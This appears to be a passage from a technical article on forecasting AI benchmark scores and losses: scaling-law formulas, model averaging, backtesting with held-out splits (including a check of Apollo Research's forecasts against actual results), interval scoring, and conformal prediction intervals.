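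*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) later tested this formula on the most expensive runs from five published sets of language models, and its error was larger than the Chinchilla law's on all five. Bryant and Liu gave the formula only the amount of data as input, so it couldn't account for model size, and the comparison is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Still, a formula that predicts best on one kind of data may be a poor choice for another.

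Judging formulas by how well they extrapolate has since become more common. For example, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes held-out extrapolation points in every plot. Testing extrapolation is better than choosing by fit alone, as *Predictable Scale* did for part of the Farseer law when it picked the combination of transformations with the smallest residuals from a fixed list. With both methods, researchers still decide which formulas to try. Extrapolation tests also can't reveal bends in the curve that begin beyond the largest held-out run.

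Benchmark scores pose a similar problem near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models scores with a sigmoid and also considers a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. If the two curves meet at 50% with the same slope, the sigmoid is at 73% when the line is at 75%, a small difference compared with the sigmoid fit's typical error of about 10 points. Scores in the middle of the range therefore give little help in choosing between the curves. But when the line reaches 100%, the sigmoid is only at 88%. Forecasters who extend the trend in time horizons face a similar choice between steady and accelerating exponential growth.

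### Richer formulas

Another reply is to use a formula flexible enough to include the truth. Bryant and Liu propose one with eight fitted parameters:

$$\frac{L - E}{L_0 - L} = aN^{-\alpha} + bT^{-\beta} + cN^{\gamma}D^{-\delta}.$$

Here *D* is the number of distinct training examples and *T* is the total number seen, including repeats. $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which the analyst can calculate in advance. The last term accounts for overfitting, where a large model memorises a small data set. The Chinchilla law cannot represent this, because in that law a larger model always has a lower loss.

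Tests on nine data sets held out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests, and the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. This is good evidence for the formula, but the two failures matter to a forecaster. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, its typical error in predicting the runs with the most compute was 0.183 in the logarithm of the loss, against 0.079 for an older formula designed for repeated data. An analyst would not have known this before training those models.

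Bryant and Liu's results include another stable but wrong fit. For small networks that classify handwritten digits, the Chinchilla law's predictions for the runs that used the most compute were off by 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss. In 95% of 200 bootstrap refits, the error was between 0.328 and 0.334.

Extra parameters can also make a forecast less stable. Bryant and Liu held out four of the 35 runs in one data set. On the held-out runs with the most data, their formula's typical error was 0.014, compared with 0.037 for the Chinchilla law, but its bootstrap range reached 0.091, compared with 0.060 for the Chinchilla law. Flexible formulas are also harder to fit. Videau and colleagues could not get the nine-parameter Farseer law to fit as well as the Chinchilla law inside the full Farseer grid, where its error was 1.73% and the Chinchilla law's was 0.77%. But Bryant and Liu used a different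 fitting procedure and found that the Farseer law had a third of the Chinchilla law's error on the runs from the same source that used the most compute.

Counting parameters is not a reliable guide either. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) collects scaling formulas from earlier work, including three for training on limited data that have seven parameters each. When fitted to all the available runs, these three explained 94%, 89% and 73% of the variation in the test data.

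### Averaging over formulas

An analyst who can't choose between formulas can combine them. Suppose formula *j* has weight $w_j$, forecast $m_j$ and standard error $s_j$. The combined forecast is $m = \sum_j w_j m_j$, with variance

$$\sum_j w_j\big(s_j^2 + (m_j - m)^2\big).$$

The second term adds the disagreement between formulas. In the six-model example, the straight line and the curved formula predict 75.4% and 71.1% at a hundred times the largest compute. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 73.3%, and the disagreement adds about 2 points to the standard error. If faulty questions prevent any model from scoring above 60% on the benchmark, both formulas and any average of them are wrong.

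Bayesian model averaging gives each formula a weight proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the formula, averaged over the prior for its parameters. Both formulas have two parameters and fit the six scores equally well, so similar priors would give them similar weights. But suppose the analyst starts with a flat prior from 0 to 1 for the curved formula's exponent, then widens it to run from 0 to 10. The best fit stays the same, but the marginal likelihood falls about tenfold because most of the new prior covers exponents that fit badly. The formula's weight drops from 50% to 9%, and the combined forecast rises from 73.3% to 75.0%.

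The list of candidates also affects the predictions. In an example from *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), the true distribution is normal with mean 3.4, and no candidate has that mean. Adding a copy of the candidate with mean 4 changes the Bayesian weights as much as doubling its prior probability would, and the predictions get worse. A forecaster who tries five similar power laws and one sigmoid also favours power laws before looking at the data, unless the prior weights account for the similarity.

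Stacking avoids the problem with copies by choosing the weights that would have predicted left-out observations best. It maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j w_j\, p_j(y_i \mid y_{-i}),$$

where $p_j(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ is the probability density that formula *j*, fitted without observation *i*, gives to that observation. In the 2017 example, adding copies left the stacked forecast essentially unchanged. Stacking also predicted better than Bayesian averaging except in very small samples, which is a serious exception for scaling curves.

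For extrapolation, stacking has the same weakness as cross-validation, because its scores come from the measured range. When two curves nearly coincide there, almost any weights give nearly the same score. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) compares two ways of weighting statistical models that software generates from a written description of a problem. Bayesian averaging put most of the weight on a single model and stacking spread it over several, yet their held-out scores matched on every task. The two sets of weights were equally good for new data of the same kind, but they could give very different forecasts where the models diverge.

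*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) lets the weights vary with the input, so one formula can get more weight for small models and another for large ones. To predict results for a model outside the range of the data, the analyst then has to extrapolate the weights as well as the curves.

Prior judgement also affects how each formula is fitted. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) fits a power law with a floor by Bayesian methods, using priors that cover the values the researchers consider plausible for the floor, the exponent and the noise. When the data barely constrain the floor, the forecast's error bar at large scales depends heavily on the floor's prior. Vague priors also influence the forecast. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) combines three families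 of curves to predict how a model's accuracy will change during training. It rejects an earlier, supposedly uninformative prior because nearly all of its probability was on impossible curves, such as those with accuracies below 0 or above 100%. Its own prior excludes such curves and assumes low noise. These judgements are sensible, and analysts should report them with the forecast, along with how much the forecast changes under other reasonable choices.

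Well-chosen new runs can reduce the dependence on priors. *Spend Less, Fit Better* keeps several different well-fitting solutions and picks the next training run by how much it should reduce the uncertainty at the target scale, relative to its cost. In the six-model example, adding a model with ten times the largest compute would help little, because the two formulas differ by only 1.2 points there and the noise in a single score is at least 1.1 points. At a hundred times the largest compute, they differ by 4.3 points, so one model could probably distinguish them, but training it would mean paying for the run that the forecast was meant to inform.

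## Test splits that imitate the extrapolation

A developer who can't afford the larger run can test the extrapolation on existing models by holding out the largest or newest ones, fitting the curve to the rest and measuring how far its predictions miss. Forecasters call this a backtest. It differs from ordinary cross-validation only in how the analyst picks the held-out models, which should differ from the models used to fit the curve in the same way that the new model will differ from all those measured so far.

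### Four ways to split

| Split | What the analyst holds out | Prediction it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Single results, drawn by lot | A missing score for a model and a benchmark that both have many other scores |
| By group | Every result of a model family, or every result on a task | A new family or task within the range already covered |
| By scale | Every model above some size or amount of compute | A larger model of the same kind |
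| By date | Everything released after a cutoff | Systems released in the coming months |

A split by scale within one model family keeps the training data and design the same, so its errors leave out the effects of a change in recipe. A split by date includes those effects, along with those of larger models and better elicitation, because all of these change together over time. A split by group may not test extrapolation, since the curve only has to interpolate if the held-out family has models of middling size. Analysts can split METR's time-horizon data, discussed later, by leaving out one family at a time.

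### Near-duplicates in random folds

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, shows how much the split matters. It uses 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by researchers, and covers 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. Each result is one model's score on one task, with zero, one, two, three or five worked examples in the prompt. Ye, Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of predictor to fill in held-out results.

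With random folds, a small neural network explained 95.1% of the variance in the held-out scores (an R² of 0.951). But a model's score on a task with two examples in the prompt is easy to guess if the training data includes its scores on that task with one and three examples. The random split put 80% of the results in training, so when a result had four others from the same model and task, at least one of them was in training about 99.8% of the time.

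Suppose each model has its own strength or weakness on each task, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the number of examples adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. If we predict a score by averaging two siblings (scores for the same model and task with different numbers of examples), the typical error is $2\sqrt{1.5}$, or 2.4 points. Without siblings, we have no data on the model's particular strength or weakness on that task, so the typical error is at least $\sqrt{10^2+2^2}$, or 10.2 points. A random split would give an error estimate close to 2.4 points even if the analyst needed predictions for new combinations of model and task.

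Ye and colleagues made their splits progressively harder by keeping related results together. The typical errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the split keeps together | Neural network, R² | Neural network, typical error | Boosted trees, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 0.951 | 0.050 | 0.951 |
| All results of one model on one task | 0.925 | 0.062 | 0.910 |
| All results of one family on one task | 0.892 | 0.074 | 0.821 |
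| All results of several families on many tasks | 0.860 | 0.084 | 0.771 |

The neural network did much better than boosted trees (which add up the predictions of many small decision trees) on the hardest split, but the random split gave no reason to prefer it. The network's R² also varied little across the random folds, with a standard deviation of 0.0014, about a sixty-fifth of the drop from the first row to the last.

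Even the hardest split is fairly easy, because the training data still included the held-out families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the held-out tasks. This suits a developer who has tested a new family on some benchmarks and wants to estimate the rest. A developer who hasn't trained the family yet has none of its scores to work from.

Data on current AI systems contains near-duplicates, such as one model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, dated updates of the same model, and fine-tuned versions of a shared base model. An analyst should normally keep each set of near-duplicates on one side of the split.

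### Holding out the largest models

Ye and colleagues also tested real extrapolation. Predicting scores with three examples in the prompt from scores with zero to two worked well, with an R² of 0.93. Predicting the scores of the largest model in a family from everything else was harder. For the largest GPT-3 model, R² was 0.70 and the typical error was 0.13. For the largest PaLM model, R² was 0.15 and the typical error was 0.27, more than five times the error from random folds.

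The results of the two tests may differ because one model lay further outside the data than the other. The largest PaLM had nearly nine times as many parameters as the next largest PaLM and about twice as many as any other model in the collection. The largest GPT-3 was smaller than the largest Gopher, so the predictor's data already included a model from another family that was at least as large. This explanation is plausible, but two tests are too few to confirm it.

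In 2023, David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how extrapolation distance affects prediction error. He fitted curves to the scores of models below a compute limit and predicted the scores of those above it. For aggregate scores on a hard subset of BIG-bench, the error grew with distance and averaged about 6 percentage points over a tenfold extrapolation in compute. For individual tasks, the average error over the same distance was about 18 points.

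Those figures are averages, so an interval for a single forecast has to be wider. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, an average absolute error of 6 points would imply a 90% interval of about ±12 points.

### Cutoffs in time

To imitate a forecast of next year's systems, an analyst can use an expanding window:

1. Choose a cutoff date and remove everything that became available after it.
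2. Fit the curve to what remains, repeating every choice that the forecaster would have made from the data.
3. Predict the systems released after the cutoff, and record each error along with how far ahead the prediction reached.
4. Move the cutoff forward, add the newly released systems to the training data, and repeat.

Ratings that compare models with each other can change as new models join, so a backtest needs the ratings as they stood at the cutoff. The test procedure can also change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on a benchmark of 500 software problems from real Python projects, records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software that lets models work on the problems. Scores improved significantly, and Epoch AI re-evaluated key models. If an analyst mixed old scores for old models with upgraded scores for new ones, the gains from better software would look like faster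 progress in the models. The choice of benchmarks can also leak information from after the cutoff, because the benchmarks still in use today are the ones that models didn't solve too quickly.

A rolling window drops the oldest data as it adds new data, so every fit uses the same amount. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Intervals for Prediction Errors in Time Series Forecasting*, prefer it because errors from an expanding window are hard to interpret statistically, even when the process that generates the data stays the same. One reason is that later fits use more data and are usually more accurate, so the errors don't come from a single distribution. Rolling windows suit long series such as electricity demand. Forecasters of AI progress seldom have data on enough models to discard any, so they mostly have to accept an expanding window.

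### A forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Govind Pimpale and colleagues, Apollo Research, February 2025) tested several forecasting methods in this way and then published predictions that anyone can now check. It aimed to predict how well the best AI agent, rather than the average one, would perform at any given time. An agent here is a language model with software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps.

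The researchers compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, as a sigmoid function of either training compute or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of general ability from compute or date, and then a sigmoid to turn that measure into a score. The intermediate measure was either PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers.

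They backtested all six on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using three expanding-window splits. For the forecasts themselves they chose the route from release date to Elo to benchmark score, partly because of the backtest and partly because the data were easy to get. With release date *t*, that method is

$$\text{Elo} = a + bt, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c + d\,\text{Elo})}} .$$

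Substituting the first equation into the second gives a sigmoid in *t*, the same kind of curve as the direct method. The intermediate step lets the forecaster use Elo ratings of models that have no score on the benchmark, which helps when benchmark scores are scarce. But both methods can only forecast a sigmoid, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the shape is right.

The researchers made separate forecasts for "low elicitation", meaning a simple scaffold, and "high elicitation", based on the best publicly reported results. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They also forecast scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems scored so that 1.0 is the level of human experts. The table compares the forecasts with the median answer from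 a survey of 421 people and with the actual results, both from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

| Benchmark | Apollo Research, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (high elicitation) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (high elicitation) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (low elicitation) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

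On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 6 points too high. Both the forecast and the actual score refer to the best reported result with any scaffold, and the top score was still 80.9% in late February. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%, so assuming no progress would have missed by 9 points, only a little worse than the curve. On Cybench, the forecast was 16 points too low, but the score at the time of the survey was just 35%, so the curve did far better than assuming no progress. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and may reflect a more capable scaffold than the forecast assumed.

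The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by much more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the benchmark's own February 2026 tests, which gave every model the same simple agent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The agent isn't identical to the one in the forecast, but that probably doesn't explain why the score was 23 points higher than forecast. The researchers had expected a good scaffold to add 33 points, but by early 2026 it added about 4. Some of them had warned that the forecasts were too conservative because the data included almost no models that use extra computation for reasoning. They were right about simple agents and Cybench, but wrong about the best agents on SWE-bench Verified.

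The published error ranges came from 10,000 bootstrap samples and applied to dates. With high elicitation, scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment under the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April. The forecast date was about a month early, but the best score did not follow the forecast curve closely. It stayed near 81% for months and then rose by 13 points at once.

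The central forecast for a score of 1.0 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that level by the end of 2025, at least on the five tasks. The range contained the outcome, but it was nearly eight years wide, so the outcome was unlikely to fall outside it. Simple agents were forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with a minimal agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

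The benchmark probably did not measure the same thing throughout. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that the benchmark had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on its problems or solutions. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model without prior information about the tests might therefore have struggled to score far above 84%, and the later scores could partly reflect contamination. A backtest on six other benchmarks, none of which tested agents, could not have revealed these problems.

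### An interval that widens with distance

An analyst can use the errors from a backtest to set the width of the next interval. In the six-model example from the start, the developer can fit the line to the three smallest models and predict the other three, then repeat this, adding one model to the fit each time. Each error is the actual score minus the forecast, in percentage points.

| Models in the fit | One step ahead | Two steps | Three steps |
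|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 to 4 | −1.5 | −0.9 | |
| 1 to 5 | 0.3 | | |

The average miss is 1.7 points, compared with 1.15 for random folds averaged over every possible split. Part of the increase comes from fitting the line to fewer models.

A simple rule for the spread *s* of the errors at distance *d* is

$$s(d)^2 = a^2 + b^2d^2 .$$

The constant represents noise and other errors that don't depend on distance. The second term represents errors that grow in proportion to distance, as happens when the slope is wrong or the true line bends just after the last point. If the true relationship curves steadily away from the line, errors grow faster than this and the rule's intervals will be too narrow at long distances.

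Regressing the six squared errors on squared distance gives $a^2 = 2.10$ and $b^2 = 0.54$. The model with ten times the largest compute is two steps ahead, so the spread there is $\sqrt{2.10 + 4 \times 0.54}$, or 2.1 points. Multiplying the spread by 1.645 gives a 90% interval of 59.7 to 66.5% around the forecast of 63.1%. At a hundred times the largest compute, four steps ahead, the interval is 70.0 to 80.8%, which includes the 71.1% that the rival formula predicts. But no test reached four steps, so the developer is extrapolating the interval's width as well as the score.

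These numbers are less reliable than they look. The largest model's score appears in three of the six errors, and the multiplier of 1.645 assumes that the errors are normal and their spread is known. With so few errors, the estimate of $b^2$ can be negative. In that case, an analyst should not let the interval narrow with distance, and should probably take the rate of widening from a larger set of similar forecasts.

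Scores near 0 or 100% need a different scale, because an interval of 87 ± 15% would include scores above 100%. The usual solution is to calculate errors in log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and convert the ends of the interval back to percentages. An interval of one log-odds unit either side of 87% runs from 71 to 95%. For losses, which are always positive, calculating errors in logarithms keeps the interval above zero.

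Intervals based on the average backtest error and its standard error can be much too narrow for the next few points. Xu and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated data, predicting the average error over the next 20 points of a series of 1,000. The nominal 90% intervals contained the actual error only 12.8% of the time. They contained the average error over many repetitions of the whole simulation 78.0% of the time. Using more past windows makes the estimate of the long-run average more precise, but it doesn't make the next 20 points less variable. Xu and colleagues' own method uses quantiles of held-out errors, as conformal prediction does, and its coverage was close to 90%.

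### Checking coverage and width together

Once the intervals exist, the obvious check is to count how many contain the outcome. Coverage alone is easy to game, though. A forecaster who says "0 to 100%" nine times out of ten and gives an absurdly narrow range the tenth time will have about 90% coverage. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from *l* to *u* with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$ and an outcome *y*, it is

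$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0),$$

and lower is better. For 90% intervals, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so every point by which the outcome falls outside costs as much as 20 points of width.

Suppose one forecaster had given an interval of 84 to 90% around Apollo Research's SWE-bench forecast and another had given 71 to 95%. The outcome was 80.9%, so the first would score 6 + 20 × 3.1 = 68 and the second 24. If the outcome had been 87%, they would have scored 6 and 24.

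With the penalty of $2/\alpha$, a forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the true 5th and 95th percentiles. This is because the score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of two pinball losses, the penalties that statisticians use to fit quantiles, one for each end of the interval. If the errors are normal with standard deviation *s*, correct 90% intervals have an average score of 4.1*s*. Intervals half as wide average 6.3*s* and intervals twice as wide average 6.6*s*, so the two mistakes worsen the score by about the same amount.

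Comparing forecasters by interval score works only if their forecasts are similarly difficult. Someone who predicts only one month ahead will usually score better than someone who predicts two years ahead, however well each judges uncertainty. It also helps to calculate coverage separately for short and long distances, because in a combined figure, intervals that are too wide at short distances can hide intervals that are too narrow at long ones.

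### How little 5 or 20 tests reveal

Backtests of AI forecasts usually contain few tests. If the tests were independent, the chances of a good result would be as follows.

| Result | True coverage 90% | True coverage 80% | True coverage 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 inside | 59% | 33% | 17% |
| At least 4 of 5 inside | 92% | 74% | 53% |
| At least 18 of 20 inside | 68% | 21% | 4% |

If all five test results fall inside their prediction intervals, the true coverage could still be as low as 55%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If 18 out of 20 results fall inside their 90% intervals, the observed coverage matches the intended 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 68 to 99%. An analyst would need roughly 70 to 80 independent tests to have an 80% chance of detecting that supposed 90% intervals really cover 80%, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

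Overlapping tests provide even less information because their results are correlated, as they are for repeated splits of the same data. If any two hits have a correlation of $\rho$, *m* tests give as much information as only $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. The standard errors below assume a true coverage of 90%.

| Tests | Correlation | Equivalent independent tests | Standard error of measured coverage |
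|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 13 points |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 20 points |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 7 points |
| 20 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 17 points |

If tests have a correlation of 0.3, they can't give more information than 3.3 independent tests, however many there are. The 0.3 is illustrative, but some correlation is almost unavoidable because backtests with successive cutoffs share most of their training data and often predict the same later models. Apollo Research's three splits and six benchmarks make 18 combinations, all based on the same 38 models.

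Forecasts by different people can overlap in the same way. The scenario "AI 2027" predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The survey's median and Apollo Research's curve were also too high on that benchmark. These are not three independent signs that AI forecasters are too optimistic, because slow progress on one benchmark in one year largely explains all three misses. On Cybench, the survey and the curve were both too low.

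### Choosing a method and then quoting its error

An analyst who backtests several methods will naturally use the one with the smallest error. That error is likely to underestimate the error to expect in the next forecast, because it was probably the smallest partly by luck. Suppose six methods all have a true average error of 5 points, and a short backtest measures each with a standard error of 1 point. If the measurement errors are independent and normal, the smallest of the six measured errors will be 3.7 points on average. An interval based on that figure would be about a quarter too narrow.

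Methods tested on the same models tend to do well or badly together, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.7 between the measurement errors, the winner's measured error would be 4.3 points. The bias was also smaller for Apollo Research than if it had simply picked the method with the lowest error, because the availability of data influenced its choice. But the analyst should count every discarded variant, including other starting dates, rules for excluding outliers and sets of benchmarks, and there are often far more than six.

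Tuning a predictor on even a few of the held-out model's results can raise its score greatly. When Ye and colleagues held out the largest PaLM model, they normally used data from the smaller models to choose the predictor's settings and when to stop training it. In a second version, they used a tenth of the large model's results for those choices and scored the predictor on the other nine tenths. The training data were the same, but R² rose from 0.15 to 0.57. For the largest GPT-3 model, it rose from 0.70 to 0.82. Forecasters have no such results for a model that hasn't been trained yet. An analyst who keeps adjusting a method until it predicts last year's models well is using the same kind of information, and should expect a larger error on next year's.

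The usual remedy is to keep the last cutoff out of the selection. The analyst chooses a method on the earlier cutoffs, scores only that method on the last one, and then refits it to all the data for the real forecast. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they looked for a small set of tasks that could stand in for all of BIG-bench. They used one family to choose the set and another to evaluate it, and reported the average over all 30 ordered pairs of the six families. (To save computation, the search itself used only one of those pairs.)

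The last cutoff may supply too few errors to set the width of an interval. A reasonable compromise is to use all the methods tried, including the rejected ones, to estimate how errors grow with extrapolation distance, then use the last cutoff to check that the interval isn't far too narrow. Forecasters can also register their predictions before the new model exists, as Marin did for Delphi, so that the outcome can't influence the choice of method. Each registered forecast provides one clean test, so a developer who trains two frontier models a year would need 35 years to collect 70.

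## Intervals built from held-out errors

The backtest interval for the six-model example used a spread multiplied by 1.645, which assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, doesn't need that assumption because it takes the interval's width directly from a ranked list of held-out errors. Its coverage guarantee holds for any fitted curve, even one that fits badly, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones.

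### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the measured models at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of *n* models.
2. Fit the curve to the fitting set only.
3. Calculate the size of each calibration model's error, $R_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$.
4. For a desired coverage of $1-\alpha$, let *q* be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these errors. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
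5. Report the interval $\hat f(x_*) \pm q$.

Suppose the curve forecasts a score of 47% for a new model, and nine calibration models have errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1 points. For 90% coverage the rank is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so *q* is 3.1 and the interval runs from 43.9% to 50.1%. For 80% coverage the rank is 8, and the interval runs from 44.6% to 49.4%.

With eight calibration models, a 90% interval would need the ninth smallest error, but there are only eight, so the interval is infinite by convention. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration models for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

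The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and coverage from a single small set can be well below that. In the example, *q* is the largest of nine errors, so the interval's true coverage is below 80% if all nine come from the smallest 80% of possible errors. With independent draws, this happens for 0.8⁹, or 13%, of calibration sets.

### The step that needs exchangeability

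*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of the guarantee. Adding the new model's error to the *n* calibration errors gives a list of *n* + 1 errors. The new error is at most *q* exactly when it is among the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ smallest in this longer list. If the errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. The coverage is therefore $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

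Only the claim about equally likely ranks needs exchangeability. The rest is arithmetic about sorted lists and holds for any data.

A run larger than every calibration run always ranks first in compute, which violates the theorem's assumption. The interval can still be valid, because the proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the fitted curve were exactly right and the noise equally large at every scale, the new error would be equally likely to have any rank. In practice, errors usually grow with extrapolation distance, so the new error tends to rank near the top.

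The loss of coverage can be large. Suppose the errors are normal and there are many calibration runs. If the new error has twice the standard deviation of the old ones, a nominal 90% interval has 59% coverage. If it has the same standard deviation but the curve is off by three standard deviations at the new point, coverage is 9%.

### Jackknife+ and CV+

Split conformal prediction fits the curve to only part of the data, which is costly when there are few models. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, proposed two methods that use every model for both fitting and calibration. Jackknife+ fits *n* curves, each without one model, and records how far each curve misses the model it left out. CV+ does the same with *K* folds. Both then combine each miss $R_i$ with the forecast of the curve that produced it:

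$$\Big[\ \lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor\text{-th smallest of } \hat f_{-i}(x_*) - R_i,\quad \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } \hat f_{-i}(x_*) + R_i\ \Big],$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ is the curve fitted without model *i* (or, for CV+, without its whole fold).

Here is the calculation for the six-model example, with the three folds from the start and a forecast at ten times the largest compute:

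| Model | Forecast without its fold | Miss | Forecast minus miss | Forecast plus miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.65 | 0.05 | 62.60 | 62.70 |
| 2 | 63.20 | 1.00 | 62.20 | 64.20 |
| 3 | 63.97 | 1.95 | 62.02 | 65.92 |
| 4 | 62.65 | 1.75 | 60.90 | 64.40 |
| 5 | 63.97 | 1.36 | 62.61 | 65.32 |
| 6 | 63.20 | 0.20 | 63.00 | 63.40 |

Six models are too few for a 90% interval. The highest level they allow is 6/7, or 86%, and that interval runs from 60.9%, the smallest value in the fourth column, to 65.9%, the largest in the fifth. An interval of the same nominal level based only on the spread of fold predictions would run from 62.2% to 64.1%, well under half as wide.

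The CV+ interval is wider because the misses also include the noise in individual scores and any error the refits share within the measured range. But the misses all come from inside that range, so they stay the same however far ahead the forecast reaches. At a hundred times the largest compute, CV+ gives 73.1 to 78.3%, which is barely wider than before and excludes the 71.1% that the rival formula predicts. The backtest interval for the same distance, 70.0 to 80.8%, included that value.

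### Why the guarantee is 1 − 2α

Jackknife+ guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for exchangeable data, so a nominal 90% interval could in theory cover as little as 80%. Comparing the models in pairs shows where the factor of two comes from. With 19 measured models and one new one, each comparison fits the curve to the 18 models outside the pair, predicts both members of the pair, and records which has the larger error.

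If the new score lies outside the 90% jackknife+ interval, the new model has lost at most one of its 19 games. Suppose *s* of the 20 models have such a record. They play *s*(*s* − 1)/2 games among themselves, and each game has one loser. Since each model loses at most once, *s*(*s* − 1)/2 can't exceed *s*, so *s* is at most 3. Exchangeability makes the new model equally likely to be any of the 20, so the interval misses at most 3 times in 20, or 15%. The same argument for any *n* gives a miss rate below $2\alpha$.

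Barber and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which coverage comes close to $1-2\alpha$ in large samples, so no better proof can remove the factor of two. Actual coverage is usually near $1-\alpha$, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that the guarantee approaches that level when the fitting method is stable. The guarantee for CV+ falls below $1-2\alpha$ by at most $\sqrt{2/n}$. For six models in three folds, the nominal 86% interval is guaranteed only 59% coverage, and only if the new model is exchangeable with the old ones.

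An analyst might prefer to centre the interval on the curve fitted to all the data, as the ordinary jackknife does. That version has no coverage guarantee without further assumptions, and Barber and colleagues give a contrived example in which its coverage is zero. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the full curve is fitted to one more observation than each refit, so its error on a new case isn't quite comparable with the refits' errors. This hardly matters for a straight line, which has only two parameters. In the six-model example, extending the interval from the full fit by the largest held-out error in each direction gives 61.2 to 65.1%, similar to CV+.

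### Weights, and why they fail beyond the data

Conformal prediction can allow for covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration error by the ratio *w*(*x*) of how common its input is among new cases to how common it is among old ones. With *n* calibration runs, the weights are

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x_*)}, \qquad p_* = \frac{w(x_*)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x_*)} .$$

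The interval's half-width is the smallest *q* for which the errors up to *q* have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The remaining weight, $p_*$, belongs to the new case. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. Ordinary split conformal intervals with a nominal level of 90% had an average coverage of 90.2% on test data with the same mix of inputs as the calibration data. On test data with a deliberately shifted mix, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights restored it to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weights, because a few points then carried much of the total. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of calibration points at

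$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} .$$

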